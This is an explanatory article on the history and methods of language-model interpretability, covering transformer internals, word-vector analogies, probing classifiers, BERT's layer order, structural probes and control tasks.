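# Probing, BERTology and Causal Mediation: What Transformer Interpretability Owes to NLP

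## What is inside a language model, and which research traditions studied it?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need this kind of study because nobody writes the rules they follow. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training then sets the model's weights, which are billions of unlabeled numbers.

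Two groups of researchers have separately studied what happens inside language models. From about 2015, people in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to handle human language, developed ways to examine their models' internal states. A second group started with image models, turned to language models in 2021, and popularized the name "mechanistic interpretability." Both came to study the same kind of network, the transformer, often with similar tools. How much the second group owes to the first is still disputed, and the debate is hard to follow without knowing what a transformer contains.

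### One sentence through a transformer

A language model's job is to continue a text, such as "The capital of France is". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation step by step. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, serves here as the example for concrete sizes.

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 entries in GPT-2). Here each word is one token. The model then looks up each token's row in a table called the embedding matrix. This produces five vectors of 768 numbers each, one per position in the text. GPT-2 adds information about word order to these vectors.

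Twelve layers then update these vectors. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and each block computes a new vector for each position and adds it to the existing one. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. Its value at any intermediate point is an activation, or hidden state, and most methods in this field begin by recording activations.

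Attention moves information between positions. A block contains several attention heads (12 per layer in this model) working in parallel. At position i, a head computes

a_ij = softmax over j of [ (x_i W_Q) · (x_j W_K) / √d_head ]

output_i = Σ_j a_ij x_j W_V W_O, for all positions j ≤ i

where x is the residual stream vector and the W's are learned matrices. The first line produces relevance scores, which the softmax function turns into positive weights that sum to 1. The second line gathers a transformed copy of each earlier vector, in proportion to its weight. Suppose that at the word "is" some head gives weight 0.7 to "France" and 0.2 to "capital". It then adds to the stream at "is" a vector made mostly from what the stream held at "France". The matrices W_Q and W_K settle where the head looks, while W_V and W_O settle what it carries over, so a picture of the weights alone shows only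 half of what the head does.

The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix W_in to get a longer list of numbers (3,072 in this model), passes each one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W_out to get back to 768 numbers. Each of the 3,072 values is a neuron. One can think of a neuron as a small rule that compares the residual stream with a pattern, its column of W_in, and adds a vector, its row of W_out, more strongly when the match is better.

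After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. In a well-trained model, "Paris" gets one of the highest probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs again.

Every block adds its output to the stream, so the final vector equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and feed-forward blocks. The score for "Paris" therefore splits into a contribution from each component, as Ferrando and colleagues show. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step between the blocks, complicates this sum, so analysts usually treat its scale factor as a constant. A more important limitation is that later components take the output of earlier ones as their input. A head in layer 3 may contribute almost nothing to "Paris"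 directly and still be indispensable, because a head in layer 9 depends on it. The sum alone does not reveal this dependence, so finding it requires an experiment on the running model.

### GPT, BERT and the LSTM

The condition j ≤ i above means that no position can use information from later words. Decoder-only models such as GPT need this restriction because they are trained to predict the next token, which they could otherwise read directly from the input. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the decoder-only architecture is standard for GPT, Gemini and Claude.

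BERT, which Google released in 2018, has much the same parts but drops the restriction, so every position can attend to every other, left and right. Next-word prediction would be pointless in such a model, so BERT trains on a different task. The training software picks about 15% of the tokens, replaces most of them with a mask marker, and trains the model to predict the originals. Given "The capital of ___ is Paris", BERT can use "Paris" to fill the gap, whereas a GPT-style model can use only "The capital of". This training leaves BERT poorly suited to writing text. Its users mostly took its activations as input to other tasks, such as classifying reviews or finding names, which made it natural to ask what information those activations held.

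Before transformers, the leading language models were recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and keep a single running state. The most successful type was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which dates from 1997. It maintains a cell state c, and in the standard version updates it at each word t by

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · g_t

where g_t is new content and the "gates" f_t and i_t, lists of numbers between 0 and 1, control how much old content to keep and how much new content to let in. A third gate decides how much of the cell state to expose as the hidden state. Consider "The keys to the cabinet are". To choose "are" over "is", an LSTM has to carry the fact that "keys" is plural through three more updates, in a vector that also holds everything else about the sentence. An attention head can fetch it from "keys" in one step.

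| | LSTM | BERT | GPT-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context available at a word | Earlier words, through one running state | The whole text | Earlier tokens, directly |
| Usual training task | Next word, or translation | Recover hidden tokens | Next token |
| Internal parts to examine | Hidden state, cell state, gates | Residual stream, attention heads, feed-forward neurons | Same as BERT |

These differences determined which methods researchers could carry over from one kind of model to another. A method that needs only a vector works on the models in all three columns, and *Transformer-specific Interpretability* (Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers quickly adapted such general-purpose techniques to transformers. Methods built around heads and the residual stream came later. The change from BERT to GPT was smaller, and Ferrando and colleagues judge that most of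 what they report about decoder-only models remains relevant to models like BERT. But *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly excludes the early studies of heads in BERT-based models, so a newcomer who starts there will miss the work that first catalogued heads.

### Words as vectors, concepts as directions

The habit of treating a direction in a network's activation space as a concept is older than the transformer, and its best-known source is a pair of papers from 2013. In one of them, *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig examined the word vectors that a recurrent language model had learned in its input layer. They found that a given relation between words corresponded to a roughly constant offset between their vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector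 for "woman" gives a result very close to the vector for "queen". This method correctly answered almost 40% of their grammatical analogy questions.

The second paper, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013), introduced the software that became known as word2vec. Its method removed the computationally demanding hidden layer and trained word vectors on simple prediction tasks. One version predicts a word from the four words before it and the four after; the other, skip-gram, predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. The vectors were tested on 19,544 analogy questions. With the same training text and vector length, accuracy on questions of meaning was 9% for the recurrent network's vectors and 55% for skip-gram's. On grammatical questions it was 36% and 59%. Paris − France + Italy gave Rome. The published examples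 also include errors, such as completing "big is to bigger as small is to" with "larger".

Most retellings omit that the search for the nearest word skips the three words in the question. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, included them, the nearest word was one of the three 98% of the time. For example, king − man + woman usually lands nearest to "king". Linzen also tried a baseline that ignores the offset and returns the word closest to the third one. It scored 70% on plurals, because the word closest to "banana" is "bananas". Averaged over all categories, the offset method beat the baseline by 36 percentage points in one set of vectors, so the offsets do carry information. But *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) argues that the method fails when the input words are included because the offsets for different word pairs are not similar enough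 to support the arithmetic.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives this regularity from the statistics of text. In its model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes (royal or not, feminine or not), and each attribute independently raises or lowers the chance that two words occur together. The joint effect is therefore a product of one factor per attribute. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so word vectors built from the logged co-occurrence table are linear in the attributes and the analogy holds exactly. Real text is noisier, but the model still accounts for a puzzling earlier finding that analogies survive even after researchers delete every co-occurrence of pairs such as "king" and "queen" from the corpus.

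None of this guarantees that transformers store concepts the same way, because a word2vec vector is fixed for each word, whereas a transformer activation depends on the whole context. The proposal that they do is called the "linear representation hypothesis". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave it its current form, that features of the input correspond to directions in activation space. A single neuron is the special case of a direction along one coordinate axis. These axes are special in the feed-forward block, where the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, but not in the residual stream. One could rotate all the residual stream's vectors, adjust the weights to match, and have the same model, so researchers look for directions there rather than meaningful single coordinates.

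The linear representation hypothesis has held up in part. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many concepts with a linear direction, including sentiment, gender and the latitude of places. It also lists clear exceptions, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Whether a concept appears linear can also depend on how researchers label it. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear classifier recovered whether a square held a black or a white piece only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy reached 99%. Barez and colleagues conclude that linearity is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law, which seems right on this evidence.

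### Two traditions

NLP researchers asked whether a translation system's hidden state records linguistic information, such as which words are verbs, how long the sentence is, or which noun a verb must agree with. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the first classifiers built to answer such questions to 2015, when researchers trained them on static word vectors. Work on translation models followed, and then work on BERT, which outperformed its predecessors for reasons nobody could explain. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) dates focused studies of linguistic structure in neural models to 2016, mostly on LSTMs, and lists the main tools: the geometry of representations, attention maps, probing classifiers, and the analysis of individual neurons. The field had its own workshop by 2018.

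The vision researchers asked what each unit in an image network computes. Work in 2014 had visualised the filters of AlexNet, an influential image classifier, and found edge detectors in the first layers and more complex patterns in deeper ones. From 2020, a group around Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, tried to read whole algorithms, or "circuits", from the weights that connect such units. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that interpretability in computer vision had until then mostly meant highlighting the pixels that influenced a prediction. The group moved to transformers in 2021 and changed its unit of analysis. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) observes that circuit studies of image models have centred on neurons, channels and features, while those of language models trace connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks. NLP researchers had been studying attention heads in BERT since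 2019.

### Priority, borrowing and reinvention

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that this overlap led many NLP researchers to accuse the newcomers of "rediscovering" established methods. The accusation conflates three relations that need different evidence. Priority means only that one work came first. Borrowing means the later authors knew the earlier work and credit it. Reinvention means they arrived at the same idea independently.

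Publication dates can show which paper came first, but not whether it influenced later work. Lee and colleagues searched for every paper that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis". The first, from 1976, is about how people picture numbers along a mental line. The next, from 2001, is about how animals order stimuli, and a 2007 paper uses a variant of the phrase for a problem in classification. None of these papers is about directions in language models. The phrase became common only after the work of Elhage and colleagues, with 11 new papers using it in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

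Elhage and colleagues cite word2vec arithmetic as one of the findings that led them to think of features as directions, so here the circuits tradition borrowed from NLP and acknowledged it. The same list includes interpretable neurons in image models and results on image generators. We can tell from the citation that they knew the word2vec work, but not how much they needed it.

Reinvention is the hardest of the three to establish because its main evidence is a missing citation. Researchers might omit a citation because they had never heard of the earlier work, but they might equally have absorbed the idea without remembering where. Two groups may also have drawn on the same earlier source. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to research on word meaning that preceded the 2013 analogies and used similar methods on vectors built by other means. Mueller and colleagues go back further and suggest that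 the first mechanistic interpretability study was arguably the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, because it examined every weight of a small network and worked out the rule the network had learned. That is a fair claim to priority, but establishing inheritance would require evidence that somebody in 2020 got the idea from that paper.

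## How does a probing classifier work, and what did it find?

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that predicts a chosen property of a text from another model's activations. If the probe can distinguish singular from plural nouns in sentences outside its training data, the activations must carry information about grammatical number. Barez and colleagues place the method's most productive years between 2016 and 2019.

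### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's layer 5 activations, each a list of 768 numbers, record parts of speech (noun, verb and so on). The experiment has five steps.

1. Freeze the model's weights. Otherwise training could rearrange the activations to suit the probe, and the result would describe the altered model.
2. Run a few thousand sentences through the model and save the layer-5 activation at every word.
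3. Attach a label to each saved vector, usually from a corpus in which linguists have marked every word's part of speech.
4. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the vector alone. It never sees the word itself.
5. Measure its accuracy on sentences kept out of training.

The simplest classifier is linear. For an activation h it computes

p(label | h) = softmax(W h + b)

where W has one row per label and b has one number per label. With 17 parts of speech, the probe has 17 × 768 + 17 = 13,073 parameters, about a ten-thousandth as many as the smallest GPT-2. Training adjusts them to minimise the average of −log p(correct label). This problem is convex, meaning that it has no false minima where training could get stuck.

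A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If 30% of the words are nouns, a rule that always answers "noun" scores 30%. Early probing papers used quite different baselines, and the choice of baseline often matters more than the score.

### From word vectors to sentences

Two of the earliest NLP probing papers appeared at the same conference in Lisbon in September 2015, and both examined static word vectors. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers on vectors from seven languages to predict a word's part of speech, case, gender, number or tense. Köhn compared each score with a floor, the accuracy of always choosing the most frequent label, and a ceiling, the accuracy of giving each word its own most frequent label. A classifier using static vectors can hardly beat that ceiling, because "put" has the same vector in the present and the past tense. The better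 vectors came close to the ceiling. Skip-gram vectors reached 94.4% on part of speech, whereas an earlier study that grouped such vectors into clusters had reached 81–86%.

Köhn also proved that all the vectors to which a linear probe gives the same label lie in one convex region of the space. Suppose "noun" gets the highest score at two points x and y. Because the scores are linear, each label's score at any point between x and y is a weighted average of its scores at the two ends, so "noun" also scores highest there. High accuracy means that real nouns mostly fall inside the "noun" region.

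The other Lisbon paper, *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, 2015), looked for facts about the world. The researchers trained a probe to predict entries in the knowledge base Freebase from the word2vec vectors of countries. They split the data on 260 countries by country, so they tested the probe only on countries that were not in its training data. On yes-or-no attributes, such as membership of the World Bank, the probe scored 0.90. Always giving the more common answer scored 0.86, and a model that received the Freebase entries as input scored 0.96.

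The probe predicted telephone calling codes well but did worse than a constant guess on the numeric codes that the standards body ISO assigns to countries. Calling codes follow geography (those starting with 2 are mostly African), while ISO codes roughly follow the alphabet. The vector for "Kenya" need not contain the code 254, since a probe that can detect "African country" can already guess a number close to it. A probe can therefore predict one property by detecting another that correlates with it.

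In 2016 several groups moved on to whole sentences. Shi, Padhi and Knight looked for the syntax of the source sentence inside a translation system. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, tested whether a sentence vector preserves who did what to whom. They generated active and passive sentences that all contained the word "school", and trained a probe on 1,000 of them to tell whether the school was acting or being acted on. On 500 further sentences, the probe scored 91% with vectors from Skip-Thought, a recurrent sentence encoder, and 48–49% with two kinds of averaged word vectors. Averaging discards word order, so one would expect those vectors to perform at chance. Ettinger and colleagues caution that a crude word-order rule may be enough for sentences this simple. They propose adding relative clauses,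 as in "the school hired the professor that recommended the researcher", so that the nearest noun is often the wrong answer.

*Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) used 200,000 Wikipedia sentences to probe sentence vectors for length, for the presence of a given word, and for which of two words came first. With vectors from an LSTM trained to reproduce its input, the probe sorted sentences into eight length classes with 82–87% accuracy, while always guessing the most common class would give 20%. With averaged word vectors, the probe still reached 45–65%, even though averaging seems to leave no record of length.

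The explanation is statistical. If the word vectors in a sentence are independent random vectors with mean zero and expected squared length v, the average of n of them has expected squared length v/n, because the cross terms cancel in expectation. Longer sentences therefore tend to have shorter vectors, and a classifier can use this to predict sentence length. Adi and colleagues replaced every word with a random one and found that accuracy fell only slightly, as this account predicts. The vectors do contain information about sentence length, but it is a by-product of averaging, and the result doesn't show that a system built on these vectors would use it.

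In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used probes to decide between two algorithms. They trained recurrent networks with only 15 hidden units to read arithmetic expressions such as ( 8 − ( 5 − 3 ) ) one symbol at a time and output the answer. A network could do this recursively, by setting 8 aside, working out the inner bracket, then subtracting. It could also do it cumulatively, by keeping a running total and tracking whether to add or subtract the next number. The two methods require keeping different numbers in memory.

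| After reading | Recursive method holds | Cumulative method holds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 5, with 8 set aside | 3 |
| 3 | 2, with 8 set aside | 6 |
| final bracket | 6 | 6 |

Hupkes and colleagues trained "diagnostic classifiers" to predict each method's intermediate values from the hidden state at each step, and concluded that the networks followed something close to the cumulative method. This is a more demanding test than probing for part of speech, because the hypothesis specifies what the hidden state should contain at every step. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg, 2018) later applied diagnostic classifiers to Basque, whose verbs agree with the subject, object and indirect object, and tentatively found that the network relied on local cues instead of sentence structure.

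### Alain and Bengio's probes for image networks

Alain and Bengio proposed the same device for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (October 2016). They attached a separate linear classifier to each layer and trained it to predict the category the network itself had to output. They compared these probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure.

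In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probe's error was 99% on the input image, 94% after the first block, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It fell at almost every block in between. No layer can contain more information about the image than the layer it gets its input from. Formally, if X → Y → Z is a chain in which Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is mutual information. The error falls because later layers hold the information about the category in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal code. Both contain the same information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to react only from the photograph. In language models too, probe accuracy measures how accessible information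 is to a particular kind of classifier.

They also probed a network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, and its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Randomly mixing the input can make it easier to classify, so a good probe score does not by itself show that the network learned anything in training. The same caution applies to probing language models.

The citations suggest that probing developed along two separate lines. Within NLP, Ettinger and colleagues credit Gupta and colleagues, as well as neuroscientists who had used classifiers to decode brain activity. Later papers on translation led by Yonatan Belinkov and Fahim Dalvi cite Köhn. Adi and colleagues mention none of the other probing papers in their related-work discussion, although Belinkov was a co-author and soon led a probing study himself. Alain and Bengio cite none of this NLP work, even in a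 revision that includes papers from 2017. The closest predecessor they name is a 2011 study by Montavon and colleagues, who tested how easily a classifier could use each layer of an image network.

NLP therefore came first, by a year for the technique and by two months for the word "probing", which Ettinger and colleagues used at a workshop in August 2016. Independent invention still seems more likely than unacknowledged borrowing, because Alain and Bengio started from a different question, how a network gradually makes its own target easy to classify, and they name a plausible source within computer vision.

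### Translation models and ten sentence properties

Probing soon became a way to compare parts of a single network. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) trained translation systems, then used the systems' hidden states to predict each word's part of speech and morphology (the features, such as gender and number, that a word's form expresses). They varied how the system read words, which layer they probed, and which language it translated into. They also compared the encoder, which reads the source text, with the decoder, which writes the translation.

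Systems that built up each word from its characters gave better results than systems that looked up whole words. The gain was more than five percentage points for part of speech in Arabic, and it was largest for rare words. The first recurrent layer gave better predictions of word structure than the second, even though adding the second improved the translations. Belinkov and colleagues suggested that higher layers represent more of a word's meaning, but this was a guess, since their tasks did not test meaning. Other researchers soon studied the same question in BERT.

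*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) assembled ten probing tasks and applied them to three types of sentence encoder trained in eight ways. In two tasks, the classifier predicts surface properties of the sentence, namely its length and which word from a fixed list it contains. Three tasks concern syntax, covering the depth of the parse tree, the top-level phrases, and whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. In the other five, the classifier predicts the tense of the main verb, whether the subject is singular or plural, whether the object is singular or plural, whether one word has been replaced by an odd one, and whether two clauses have been swapped.

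Running all ten probes on the same vectors helps to separate what an encoder preserves from what a probe can guess. For example, swapping two neighbouring words doesn't change the average of a sentence's word vectors, so no probe on that average can detect the swap, and accuracy was about 50%. The same averaged vectors gave about 89% on tense, because the form of one verb usually shows the tense. A high score on tense is therefore weak evidence that an encoder represents sentence structure, while a high score on swapped words at least shows that it retains information about word order.

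### The order of BERT's layers

Before neural networks became standard, NLP software typically worked as a pipeline. One program tagged parts of speech, another used the tags to parse the sentence, and later ones identified semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing). *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) tested whether these kinds of information appear in the same order in BERT's layers. It cites NLP work by Shi and by Conneau, but not Alain and Bengio.

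Tenney and colleagues used a format called edge probing, which turns each task into labelling one or two stretches of text. To decide whether "he" and "the hurt man" refer to the same person, the probe receives only the activations at those words, so any information about how the two phrases relate must come from BERT. They ran eight tasks in this format, mainly on BERT-large, which has 24 layers.

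Probing each layer separately would miss information that several layers share, so they let the probe draw on all of them. For each task, it receives a weighted sum

h_i = γ Σ_ℓ s_ℓ h_i^(ℓ), with s = softmax(a)

where h_i^(ℓ) is the activation of word i at layer ℓ and layer 0 is the embedding. The numbers a and γ are learned along with the probe. The weights s_ℓ are positive and sum to 1, so one can summarise them by an average layer, the "centre of gravity":

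E_s = Σ_ℓ ℓ · s_ℓ

If the probe for a task puts weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on layers 1 to 3, the task's centre of gravity is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.1. Very different weights can give the same average. Weights of 0.45, 0 and 0.55 also give 2.1, although layer 2 has no weight. Tenney and colleagues therefore also report how far the weights are from uniform.

For their second measure, they trained a series of probes, the first with access to layer 0 only, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on, and compared their performance. If the first four probes score 60, 80, 86 and 90, the gains from adding layers 1, 2 and 3 are 20, 6 and 4, and the "expected layer" is (20 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 4 × 3) / 30, or about 1.5. This estimates the layer at which the probe can first solve a typical example, excluding examples it could solve without context.

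Both measures gave the same order: parts of speech came first, followed by constituents (phrases), dependencies (links between words), semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer version of BERT had much the same order, with each task at about the same relative depth. The sequence was less tidy than the word "pipeline" suggests. The centres of gravity in BERT-large ran only from about layer 12 for parts of speech to about layer 16 for coreference. Syntactic information tended to be concentrated in a few layers, while the weights for some semantic tasks were nearly uniform across layers. The probe could label many named entities after a single layer but continued to improve on others up to the top layer.

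The two measures also differ on which layers matter most. Most of the gains in score came in layers 1–7, but the largest weights fell on layers 9–20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shallow statistics, which are enough to guess many examples, so that only the hard ones need the later layers. For instance, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0, before BERT had used any context.

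Individual sentences could depart from the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes at first labelled "toronto" as a place. After a few layers they identified it as the thing being "smoked", and the label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after that. The semantic role helped settle what kind of name it was, which reverses the traditional sequence. BERT can do this because every layer has access to the whole sentence, whereas a program in a classical pipeline cannot correct the output of an earlier program.

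### Challenges to the layer order

The strongest challenge is that the test examples for different tasks require different amounts of context. A model can often tag a word from its neighbours alone, but linking a pronoun to a name may require connecting words twenty positions apart. If long-range links take more layers to form, coreference will appear in later layers whether or not it is a "higher" kind of information for BERT. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) examines this possibility by varying how much context each prediction requires.

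The average layer at which BERT resolves a task depends partly on the dataset's mix of context lengths. Suppose BERT resolves task A at layer 2 when the relevant words are close together and at layer 8 when they are far apart, and task B at layers 3 and 9. BERT then resolves A before B in both conditions. But if 80% of the examples of A are long-range and 80% of those of B are short-range, the averages are 6.8 for A and 4.2 for B, which reverses the order. With seven real tasks, changing the mix of context lengths produced 196 different rankings.

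Niu, Lu and Penn, in *Does BERT rediscover a classical NLP pipeline?* (2022), re-examined the evidence and found no conclusive support for a clean separation by layer. Their probe also accounted for word position, stage of training and random seed, and they found stronger regularities in these factors than in depth alone. They did not conclude that BERT lacks linguistic structure. On balance, the evidence still supports a modest tendency for local information to become accessible before information that depends on distant words. These probes cannot establish that BERT runs through the stages of a pipeline, and Tenney and colleagues themselves noted that finding a pattern does not reveal how the model uses it.

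### A parse tree in squared distances

The probes described so far predict one label at a time. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019), John Hewitt and Christopher Manning tried to recover a whole parse tree from the geometry of the activations. In a dependency tree, each word except the root attaches to one other word. In "The keys to the cabinet rusted", "keys" attaches to "rusted" and "cabinet" attaches to "keys". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "rusted" is one link from "keys" and two links from "cabinet", even though "cabinet" is next to it in the sentence.

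The structural probe is a single matrix B, which defines a squared distance between the activations of words i and j:

d_B(i, j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² = (h_i − h_j)ᵀ BᵀB (h_i − h_j)

Training chooses B to make these numbers match the tree distances d_T(i, j) over many sentences, by minimising

Σ_sentences (1/n²) Σ_(i,j) | d_T(i, j) − d_B(i, j)² |

where n is the number of words in the sentence. The same B has to work for every sentence. To turn the predicted distances back into a tree, one takes the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance.

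Squaring the distance makes an exact match with the tree distance possible. Each link in the tree can have its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. The root is then at zero, and every other word is at the sum of the vectors on its path from the root. In the example, "rusted" is at 0, "keys" at e₁ and "cabinet" at e₁ + e₂. Subtracting one word's position from another's cancels the shared part of their paths and leaves only the links between them. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the difference is the number of those links, which is the tree distance.

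Ordinary distance cannot do this in general. If three words are attached to a central word, each is one step from the centre and two steps from the other two. Every pair of the three would then have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the centre, which is impossible for three points.

Hewitt and Manning measured the share of links that the probe recovered in English newspaper text, ignoring their direction.

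| Input to the probe | Links recovered |
|---|---|
| None (join each word to the next) | 48.9% |
| ELMo word vectors, before any context | 26.8% |
| Untrained LSTM with random weights | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first LSTM layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

ELMo is a 2018 language model built from LSTMs that read in both directions. The most important comparison is with the random LSTM. Its weights contain no information about English, but it mixes each word with its neighbours, and the probe could use that to beat the simple rule of joining adjacent words. The gap of about 23 points between the random LSTM and BERT-large is therefore a better measure of what training contributed than BERT-large's lead over that rule. A matching probe for depth, which compares ‖Bh_i‖² with a word's distance from the root, identified the root in about 90% of sentences with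 BERT-large and 64% with the random LSTM.

The probe also needed few dimensions. Accuracy stopped improving once B mapped the activations to about 64 dimensions, out of the 1,024 in BERT-large. Since B is linear, a small subspace of the activations holds an approximate copy of the tree. However, B itself may have learned part of the syntax from the training trees. This objection applies to every supervised probe and prompted the control experiments of the following years.

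### Decoder models in 2025 and 2026

Results from BERT do not automatically carry over to GPT-style decoders, which process each word without access to later ones. Tenney and colleagues' other example was "china today blacked out a cnn interview", in which "china today" is a television network. BERT can correct its representation of "china" at that word, whereas a decoder can only represent the corrected meaning at a later word. Anyone probing a decoder therefore has to choose a position as well as a layer.

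In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fed sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef." to Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained linear probes to identify the subject, verb and object from the last layer's activation at the full stop. The probes were highly accurate, even though there were 77 possible subjects and objects, so a single vector encoded all three words and their roles.

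They also offer an explanation of why a linear probe can tell "chef" as subject from "chef" as object. Suppose the model has a vector f for each word and a vector r for each role, and combines them as

H = f_actor r_subjectᵀ + f_see r_verbᵀ + f_chef r_objectᵀ

If the role vectors are linearly independent, there is a vector u with r_object · u = 1 and r_subject · u = r_verb · u = 0. Multiplying H by u removes the first two terms and leaves f_chef. This operation is linear, so a linear probe can perform it. Zhang and McCoy fitted this structure, followed by a linear map, to the models' activations and accounted for more than 60% of the variance in each decoder. Probes they built directly from the fitted structure performed about as well as probes trained in the usual way.

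The evidence for grammatical roles is weaker than the evidence for a combination of word and slot. Every sentence had the same template, with the subject always as the second word, so "subject" and "second word" would produce the same scores. Passive sentences like those of Ettinger and colleagues could separate the two. The experiment also covers only the last layer of these decoders, so it doesn't settle the question of order.

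Li and Subramani's *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) does compare layers, in older models and in decoders such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Linear probes recovered a word's dictionary form best in the early layers, while its inflection (plural or past tense, for example) remained accessible throughout. This agrees with the older finding that information about individual words is available early, but there is no sign that more abstract information replaces inflection in later layers. Neither study establishes a sequence from parts of speech to coreference in decoders.

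Work on multilingual decoders has found a different pattern. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that neurons specific to one language are concentrated in the early and late layers, while computation shared between languages mostly happens in the middle. This is plausible for a model that must end by choosing a word in a particular language. The classical pipeline only analysed sentences, so it had no such final step.

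## Does a successful probe show that the model uses the information?

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information, although researchers have often written as if it did. A good score can support three claims of increasing strength. The information is present if some function of the activations predicts the property. It is easy to extract if a simple classifier can learn to find it from a modest number of examples. The model uses it if the output would change without it.

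In the earlier example, "The keys to the cabinet are", a probe might detect from the activation at "to" that the subject is plural. This would show that the information is present at "to" and, if the probe is linear, that it is easy to extract. But the model predicts "are" at "cabinet", where an attention head can copy the subject's number directly from "keys", so the information at "to" might have no effect on the prediction.

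### Untrained networks as a baseline

Zhang and Bowman (2018) used a random LSTM as a baseline before Hewitt and Manning did. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, they trained LSTMs on four tasks, including next-word prediction and translation. They then probed the hidden states for parts of speech and for "supertags", 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The probe was a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and the labelled corpus had about 50,000 sentences. With all of this data, the best trained model beat an LSTM with random weights by only 3 percentage points on parts of speech and 8 on supertags.

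Because an untrained LSTM still mixes each word with its neighbours, a large probe trained on many examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tag. Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training classifiers to identify the neighbouring words from a hidden state. The classifiers did better with the untrained LSTM than with any trained one.

They then cut the probe's training data to 1%. The untrained network scored below every trained model and below a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. The best language model lost only 2 points on part-of-speech tagging. The trained and untrained networks therefore differed mostly in how many examples the probe needed, that is, in how easily it could extract the information.

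### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and randomised the labels instead. In their control task for parts of speech, every word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. "Dog" might always have tag 7 and "ran" always tag 31. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The best possible score is roughly the share of test words that also occur in the training data. Hewitt and Liang defined

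selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and measured it on the first LSTM layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

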